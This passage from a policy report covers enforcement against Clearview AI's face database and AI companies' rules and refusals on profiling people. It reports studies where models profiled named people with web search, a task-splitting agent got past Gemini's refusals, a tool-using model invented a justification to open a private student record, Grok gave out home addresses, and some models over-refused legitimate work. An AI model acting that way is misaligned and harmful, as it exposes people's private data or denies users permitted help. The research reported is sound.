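| 10 May 2023 | Austria | GDPR Articles 5, 9 and 27: unlawful use of biometric data, no EU representative | None | Delete the complainant's data, appoint an EU representative | Ignored, according to campaigners |
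| 16 May 2024 | Netherlands | GDPR Articles 6, 9, 12, 14 and 15: no legal ground, poor information, obstructed access | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations | Not paid |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found in April 2025 that the company had paid none of it. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview ignored the EU decisions rather than challenging them.

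An authority can usually collect a fine from a company's local bank account or property, but Clearview has no European office and never fully launched in Europe. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that the Italian authority asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help just to notify the company officially. Scorza, an official at the authority, hoped a US judge might then order Clearview to cooperate, but regretted that there was no international convention to rely on. This seems optimistic, because American courts have traditionally refused to collect other governments' fines.

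Larger fines do not solve this problem. France threatened Clearview with a penalty of €100,000 a day and later charged it for the equivalent of 52 days, but this only added to a debt France could not collect. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned untargeted scraping of faces to build facial recognition databases. Its maximum fines are higher than the GDPR's, but a European authority would have the same trouble collecting them.

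The authorities have more power over people and organisations in Europe. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview was illegal. It also considered penalties against the company's directors, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* has a misleading title, because a complaint only asks prosecutors to act. If prosecutors brought charges and won, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The threat of prison might deter them more than a fine the company can ignore, but it would not remove anyone's face from the database.

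### The British appeals

Clearview did contest the British fine, arguing that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no power over it. In October 2023, a tribunal agreed. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the judges thought data protection law could apply to a company based outside the UK, but not to Clearview's kind of work. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) recounts that the tribunal based this on Clearview's clients, which by then were only police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors.

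A higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed this in October 2025. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) holds that a private company is not exempt from the law just because its customers are foreign states. The law covers foreign companies whose work relates to monitoring people's behaviour, and the judges interpreted monitoring broadly. It can include automatically collecting and sorting data that somebody else might later use for profiling, even if no human is watching.

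Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether working for foreign states exempts it. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

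Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). One likely reason is that a photo from the web often doesn't show where the person lives, so it would be difficult to remove only British faces.

Four and a half years after the fine, the British courts have dealt only with whether the regulator had the power to impose it. If Clearview loses its appeal, a tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, and the regulator would then have to collect the money from a company in the United States.

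### Private lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting biometric data such as the geometry of their faces. People can sue without waiting for a regulator. They don't have to prove a financial loss, because the act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. They can also recover legal fees. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the act.

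The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, brought the first lawsuit to restrict Clearview's business. Under a settlement in May 2022, Clearview may not give private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its earlier customers included the department store Macy's, but it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors.

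A second group of lawsuits sought money for everyone in the database. If a million people in Illinois had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. A mediator found that the company could not pay even tens of millions, so the two sides agreed to a settlement based on a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million. The people in the database would receive the stake's value if Clearview went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

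The settlement would have given people in Illinois ten shares of the money each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. In July 2026, the appeals court cancelled the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share. The case went back to the lower court, so the people in the database have received nothing from the settlement.

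The appeals court saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity, though critics had objected that this would make them shareholders who would gain if Clearview scanned more faces. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a group of US states also wanted an order to stop Clearview from using people's faces, or at least a nationwide right to opt out. The victims' lawyers chose money over privacy in a deal that made it hard to have both, because an order to stop could have made the stake worthless.

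### What changed Clearview's behaviour

The lawsuits in Illinois had more effect than the fines in Europe, even though they have not yet produced a payout for the people in the database. An American court can seize Clearview's assets or punish it for disobeying an order. The threat of damages also hurts a young company before any verdict. According to a court memo cited in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, investment and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". That is plausible, since investors have reason to avoid a company that might owe more than it is worth.

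Clearview extended its opt-out to California and Virginia when those states passed privacy laws that covered biometric data. In some other cases, it responded to a state's law by ending its business there. As of July 2026, New York had no such law, and Clearview had not extended the opt-out there.

Even in Illinois, people got only an opt-out, although the act requires a company to ask before it collects someone's data. An opt-out works only for people who have heard of Clearview and object. The lawsuits limited who could search the database, but Clearview continued to collect faces. The French authority counted over 20 billion images in 2022, the Dutch authority cited more than 30 billion in its 2024 decision, and by October 2025 Clearview claimed more than 60 billion, according to noyb. US immigration enforcement was among its paying customers in July 2026, according to Cushing and Masnick,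 who write for the technology site Techdirt.

### Searches without a central database

The authorities could at least find Clearview. The Italian authority opened its case after press reports about the company, and the Austrian complainant learned that his face was in the database by asking. CNIL could send Clearview a questionnaire, and the Dutch authority could warn the company's potential customers. Because Clearview has one central database, deleting someone's pictures from it would protect them from all its customers.

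Unlike with Clearview, the Danish authority could easily collect a fine from the landlord in Copenhagen, who owns a flat in the city, but it is unlikely to learn about the profiles. An applicant could ask the landlord for her data, just as the Austrian complainant asked Clearview, but if she applied for 20 flats, she might have to send 20 requests.

The lack of a central database helps her in one way. If she removes an embarrassing picture from her own page, an agent that searches the web next month may not find it, whereas Clearview may still have its copy.

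Faces are also harder to search for than names. An agent can look up a name with an ordinary search engine, but it can't search the whole web for a face without a database in which somebody has already converted billions of faces into numbers. Clearview no longer sells to private landlords, but PimEyes, a face search engine that Vlačihová discusses alongside Clearview in *60 miliard tváří*, is open to the public. A landlord could upload an applicant's photograph there and give the results to an agent. Regulators would still have a company with a central database to pursue, although PimEyes could prove as hard to fine as Clearview.

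When the landlord searches by name, the obvious company to pursue is the one that runs the AI model. The large AI companies have European offices and paying customers, so they could not ignore a fine as Clearview has. The Upper Tribunal's broad reading of monitoring might also cover a foreign company that stores web pages for AI agents to search. That company would reply that it collects pages to answer all kinds of questions, while Clearview's only product is a tool for finding people.

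If the landlord runs an open-weight model at home, regulators could regulate only the search engines and social networks that supply the information. Limits on bulk copying would not stop someone who looks up only 40 people.

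## AI models that refuse to profile people

The company that runs the landlord's AI model can stop the scoring before it starts, whereas a regulator or an applicant would first have to find out about it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude respectively, both forbid some kinds of scoring, and several of their rules depend on consent. In tests, however, most models readily profiled people once they could search the web, and a model cannot reliably check whether those people consented.

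### Four layers of control

An AI company can limit the use of its model in four ways. It can ban certain activities in its terms of use. It can train the model to decline certain requests, which is called a model-level refusal. It can automatically monitor for forbidden requests, often with smaller programs called classifiers, and block them. It can also suspend a customer's account.

A request may break the terms of use and still get an answer because nobody trained the model to decline it. Requests that the terms allow also sometimes get blocked, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a blocked request does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

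It is often hard to tell from outside whether a classifier or the model itself stopped a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Opus 5 was given a set of harmless questions that look harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model itself declined another 6.2%. Almost three-quarters of the mistaken refusals therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not have prevented those.

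The same model can also behave differently in different products. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, which adds safety instructions to each conversation, than when developers used the model without them. A landlord who uses another company's tool may therefore be refused less often than one who uses the app.

Until 2022, OpenAI also reviewed the applications that developers built on its models, so it could have turned down a tenant-rating service before the service rated anyone. In November 2022, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company stopped requiring developers even to register their applications and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

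An account is usually suspended after some of the harm has been done. A landlord who lost an account the week after rating 40 applicants would still have the ratings. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned several groups of accounts. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported that one group, probably based in China, had asked OpenAI's models for information about people in the US and for advice on face-swapping software.

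### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, bars customers from gathering, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information "without their authorization". The landlord could reply that public posts are not private, although some may reveal sensitive facts, such as an illness.

The same policy also bans customers from evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and it expressly includes social scoring. The ban applies even if the person consents, and it is broader than the European one because the score need not lead to worse treatment. Taken literally, it would stop a manager from using ChatGPT to write a reference that praises an employee's patience. OpenAI presumably does not enforce it that way, but customers have to guess where the limit is. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited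 Practices Requirements*, a help page for customers, describes only the narrower European ban, which is a context rule.

OpenAI can exempt chosen partners from some of its restrictions after considering the proposed use and the safeguards. Under the policy, the people affected have no say in that decision. If OpenAI made an exception for scoring, it would lift a ban that the people being scored cannot lift themselves.

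Anthropic's policy is closer to a consent rule. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, it has applied since 12 November 2026. It forbids customers to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". This seems to mean that either notification or consent is enough. If so, the landlord could email all 40 applicants to say that an AI agent would rate them, and then rate even those who objected.

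Another clause may require more of the landlord. It forbids Anthropic's customers from targeting or tracking a person by monitoring their online activities without consent, including by analysing data that somebody collected earlier. An agent that reads ten years of an applicant's posts is arguably doing that, though the landlord would answer that reading someone's posts once is not tracking.

Other clauses depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic's customers may not compile dossiers or unmask anonymous accounts to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bars agents from building profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, and it makes no exception for people who consent.

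Microsoft took a third approach and judged social scoring by its likely effects. A 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which covered companies using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, banned social scoring that would lead to unfair, unfavourable or harmful treatment. It also forbade customers to infer a person's gender, religion or exact age, which language models often do without being asked. Only approved business customers could use the service, so Microsoft at least knew who they were.

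| Company | Practice | Does the person's consent make it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Profiling people's private or sensitive information | Yes |
| OpenAI | Building facial recognition databases | Yes |
| OpenAI | Scoring people on social behaviour or traits | No |
| Anthropic | Scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour | Yes, and notice alone may be enough |
| Anthropic | Tracking people's online activities | Yes |
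| Anthropic | Compiling dossiers to harass or harm someone | No |
| Anthropic | Using agents to profile people by sensitive characteristics | No |
| Microsoft (2024) | Social scoring that leads to harmful treatment | No |
| Microsoft (2024) | Persistent tracking of a person | Yes |

Anthropic's rules on scoring used to be stricter. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from using Claude for any social scoring or for automated decisions about who gets a home. Under the current policy, a landlord may use Claude to rank rental applications if a qualified person reviews the ranking and the applicants know that AI helped produce it. The change lets people such as newcomers with no credit history agree to a rating that might help them. Anthropic also now has to rely on what the landlord says about the applicants.

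### How often models refuse

Few researchers have tested whether models refuse to profile a named person. In the most direct test, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Profiling for Pennies*, 2026) got permission from 30 computer scientists, then gave AI models each person's name and affiliation and asked for a profile. The table shows how many of the 30 requests each model refused.

| Set-up | DeepSeek V3 | Doubao 1.5 Pro | Qwen3 Coder | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
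|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 3 |
| Web search | 0 | 0 | 0 | not reported | 0 |
| The company's own research agent | not reported | 0 | 0 | 30 | not reported |
| The researchers' agent | not reported | not reported | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Without web search, the models refused many of the requests, but the refusals protected hardly anyone because almost everything in their other answers was wrong. With web search, they could find real facts, and none of them refused. Giving the models more time to reason made no difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack a safeguard against this kind of request.

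The form of a request can affect whether Gemini refuses it. When the researchers gave the whole job to Google's own research agent, it refused all 30 times. Their own agent, also running on Gemini, divided the job into smaller steps, such as suggesting search terms, judging whether a page was relevant and extracting facts from it. Gemini then refused for only one person in 30. Google's agent may also have had extra safeguards, so dividing the job might not explain the whole difference.

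The researchers used models that are at least a year old, and their subjects were academics, whose publications and jobs are public because they want people to find them. A model that summarises a scientist's career is probably doing nothing wrong, so a refusal rate of zero may be appropriate. But the researchers' agent also met no refusals in a second study, with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations.

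Models also carry out requests to identify an anonymous person, which are harder to justify. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented tables of ten customers each. One table was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. When the researchers asked a harmless question about the data, GPT-5 identified that person 13% of the time. When they asked it to find anyone who appeared in both tables, it did so 85% of the time. Claude 4.5's rate rose from 77% to 92%. Effective refusal training would have made the explicit request lower these rates.

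However, the requests came with respectable reasons, such as finding out whether a customer was posting anonymous reviews to push up a product's rating. The customers were also invented, and a model might be more careful with real people.

Ko and colleagues then added an instruction to protect privacy. When the user named a particular customer to look for, GPT-5 found that customer only 2% of the time and Claude 4.5 only 3%. GPT-5 did its other work almost as well as before, but Claude's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate comparisons between the tables. So a short instruction can prevent most identifications, but how much useful work is lost depends on the model.

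The clearest refusals concern home addresses. For *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré and colleagues gave the free version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 private individuals with little more than the word "address". Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten of them and refused outright only once. It often added phone numbers and relatives' names unprompted. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. xAI's terms of use also forbid users to violate a person's privacy, so the terms don't explain the difference.

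EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, an article from an American privacy group, describes a simpler test. Its author asked four assistants whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused, at least at first. But the question named nobody, so the assistants had no particular address to withhold. Addresses are also easy to recognise, whereas a company that wanted its model to refuse to rate people's character would first have to decide what counts as a rating.

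A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), all five models tested refused in ordinary chat to fetch a student's full academic history outside the normal procedure. In another trial, a model with access to a records tool replied that the request needed no authorisation note, then looked up the student's private record twice. The researchers classed the reply as a made-up justification. One case does not show how common the problem is. But the landlord's agent also works through tools, so refusals in chat are weak evidence of what it would do.

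AI companies also run their own tests. Anthropic uses a set of multi-turn conversations about tracking and surveillance, which it updated for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of misuse. None of the independent tests above asked a model to rate a named person's reliability, so they don't show how often today's models would refuse the landlord.

### Refusals that stop legitimate work

Models also refuse people who have good reasons to ask. *ToolSmith* (2026), which describes a system that helps AI agents search for text and images, reports that GPT-5 declined to identify people in photographs or name a researcher's employer, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so GPT-5 scored lower on some tasks than Qwen3-VL-8B, a far smaller open-weight model. A researcher with such a task would have reason to switch to the model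 with fewer safeguards.

Terms of use can be an obstacle too. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found large differences in how strict and specific they were. It identified particular difficulties for security researchers, psychologists and social scientists who work with large amounts of data.

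Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless it serves a forbidden purpose. But a reporter who suspects that a politician runs an anonymous account may send the same request as a stalker who wants to unmask a former partner. The woman in the earlier example, who wants to know whether her date is trustworthy, has a similar problem. A model could decline to score the man and still help her search for court records of violence, which would probably be more useful to her. If it refused every question about a named man, she would lose a reasonable precaution.

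There seem to be no published figures on how often models wrongly refuse journalists or people checking on their own safety. Without them, it is hard to say whether training a model to refuse more often does more good than harm.

AI companies could check who users are and let some of them profile people. Anthropic has a programme through which security researchers and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, but its policy doesn't mention a similar one for journalists. Such a programme would suit a reporter at a large newspaper better than a freelancer, and it wouldn't help someone who wants to check up on a person they have a date with that evening.

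### Why a model cannot verify consent

Suppose the landlord tells the agent that all 40 applicants have agreed to be rated. The agent has only the landlord's word for it. It could ask for signed forms, but the landlord could forge them, and the agent has no genuine signatures to compare them with.

Even genuine forms would not show whether the applicants felt free to refuse, or whether they knew that the agent would read ten years of posts. These facts matter most under European law. An applicant could also change her mind the next day and tell the landlord, who might not tell the agent.

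An AI company could ask applicants directly by sending each of them a link, as Tenant Assured did, and starting the search only after they approved it. This would prove that somebody with access to the applicant's email had agreed. But the company would then be running a tenant-screening service, with records to keep and, in the US, possibly the duties of a credit bureau.

To refuse, a model also has to detect that it is scoring someone, and a scoring job may arrive as separate tasks that each look harmless. People often split up work for innocent reasons. A model that receives a single request to summarise some public writing has no obvious reason to ask about consent, because it has no information about what the summary is for.

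A classifier that monitors a whole account might detect 40 similar requests about 40 people. But a recruiter whose applicants have all agreed would produce the same pattern, and so would a teacher writing school reports. The company would also have to analyse many private conversations to find the few that matter, and European guidance does not allow its checks to become general monitoring.

The scorer may split the job among models from different companies. No company would then have the full record, and each could still be following its own rules.

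### Possible answers to the landlord

If the agent complies, the landlord gets 40 ratings within the hour. Rating the applicants would break OpenAI's rules even if they had all agreed, because OpenAI's ban on scoring people by their traits has no exception for consent. It would also break Anthropic's rules unless the landlord had at least told the applicants. In either case, the applicants would probably never find out.

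If the agent refuses without giving a reason, it protects the applicants from this search, but the landlord may then try a different assistant or personally read the posts of the ten most promising applicants. A landlord who did not know that such a rating might be illegal will not learn it from the refusal.

The agent could instead ask whether the applicants have agreed. This would help most with landlords who had not thought about consent, some of whom would drop the request. A dishonest landlord could just say yes, but the answer would be on record, and a regulator who later investigated could use it to show that the landlord knew the rule. Yet if the agent always accepts an unsupported "yes", the question becomes a formality.

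If a landlord asks an AI agent to look for rental applicants' posts, the agent would probably do best to decline, explain why, and offer to compare the documents the applicants supplied, such as payslips, references and records of past rent payments. The agent can recognise a payslip, but it can't see whether someone agreed to a search, and comparing documents means it doesn't have to take the landlord's word for that. The applicants also know what they sent and can correct it.

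The landlord could go further and fix a formula in advance, such as one point for each year of rent paid on time. Anthropic normally requires a qualified person to review any AI ranking of rental applications, but not when the model only applies a fixed formula and makes no judgement of its own about the applicant. References would still need a human reader, because a model that turns a former landlord's letter into points is judging the applicant.

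This solution is not fair to everyone. A student who has never rented has no payment record, and might have done better if the landlord had read about her volunteering. But she can mention it in her application, and then she chooses what the landlord learns about her.

### Models that anyone can run

Most of these controls disappear when the landlord runs an open-weight model. The licence may forbid profiling, but the developer would rarely learn of a breach. That leaves the model's own refusals, which a technically skilled user can remove by training the model further.

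Open-weight models are also capable enough for much of this work. In the tests by Wen and Li described earlier, two of the five set-ups that identified the most people used open-weight models.

Some open-weight models refuse. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder declined 29 of the 30 requests in the test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, while DeepSeek V3, also open-weight, declined none. Once they could search, neither refused, but both got most of their facts wrong in that set-up. In the researchers' own agent, 78% of Qwen's facts were right. The search tools and the program around a model can therefore affect refusals and accuracy as much as the model does.

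The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company. A host can set terms, monitor requests and suspend accounts much as OpenAI does, and a regulator can find it. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer, where nobody else sees the requests.

Refusals by closed models are still useful because they deter people with only a casual interest in profiling someone. Most landlords will use whichever assistant is already on their phone, and few would set up a model at home to choose between 40 applicants. Refusals deter determined users far less, and a determined user may be a stalker, who can do more damage than a landlord.

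### The dispute over domestic surveillance

The rules that might stop a landlord have also brought Anthropic into conflict with the US government. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* summarised a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency. The company's policy forbade customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent. OpenAI's rules at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which may have permitted any legal monitoring.

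Suspects will not agree to surveillance, so a consent rule like Anthropic's in practice bans the police from using the model to track anyone. The company's dispute with the defence department was about the broader issue of surveilling the whole population.

In February 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' policies, explained that the designation could restrict purchases of Anthropic's products for military supply chains. The government was thus using its power as a customer, and the designation did not change whether mass surveillance was legal.

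Neither company's published rules fully determine what governments may do with its models. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national security and police uses, and holds all of them to its principles on mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, also rules out using them for mass surveillance. Each company decides which exceptions to make, and the people under surveillance have no say.

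### Whether companies should decide

One administration official complained to Semafor that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work. Voters can replace a government and courts can review what the police do, but nobody outside an AI company can vote on its usage policy. On this view, a software supplier should not be able to prevent a search that the law allows.

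Companies can also change their rules whenever they like. OpenAI's log lists 14 changes since February 2021, and Anthropic replaced a complete ban on social scoring by businesses with one that doesn't apply if they give notice or get consent. The objection also applies to private customers. A landlord in Houston may have to follow a rule that a company in San Francisco wrote, even if Texas law permits what the landlord is doing.

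Gizmodo replied that Anthropic's position was as much legal as moral, because American agencies have put people under surveillance without warrants and a supplier has reason not to be involved. A company is also usually free to decide what it sells, and a customer it turns away can go elsewhere. In Europe, regulators expect AI companies to build safeguards against foreseeable misuse, so the companies cannot stay neutral there. Setting no limits is also a choice, and it affects people such as those whose addresses Grok gave out.

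The reply is convincing as long as customers have real alternatives. It would be weaker if the few leading companies all refused the same lawful request, because their policies would have the effect of a law that no parliament had passed. Open-weight models make that effect unlikely for ordinary profiling, since anyone refused by a closed model can use an open one.

For the 40 applicants, the greater worry is that a company might drop its limits. A customer as large as the US government can pressure a company to drop them, and a less scrupulous competitor can take its business. The applicants have no such influence. They are not parties to the landlord's contract with the AI company, so they normally could not enforce its terms even if they learned the landlord had broken them.
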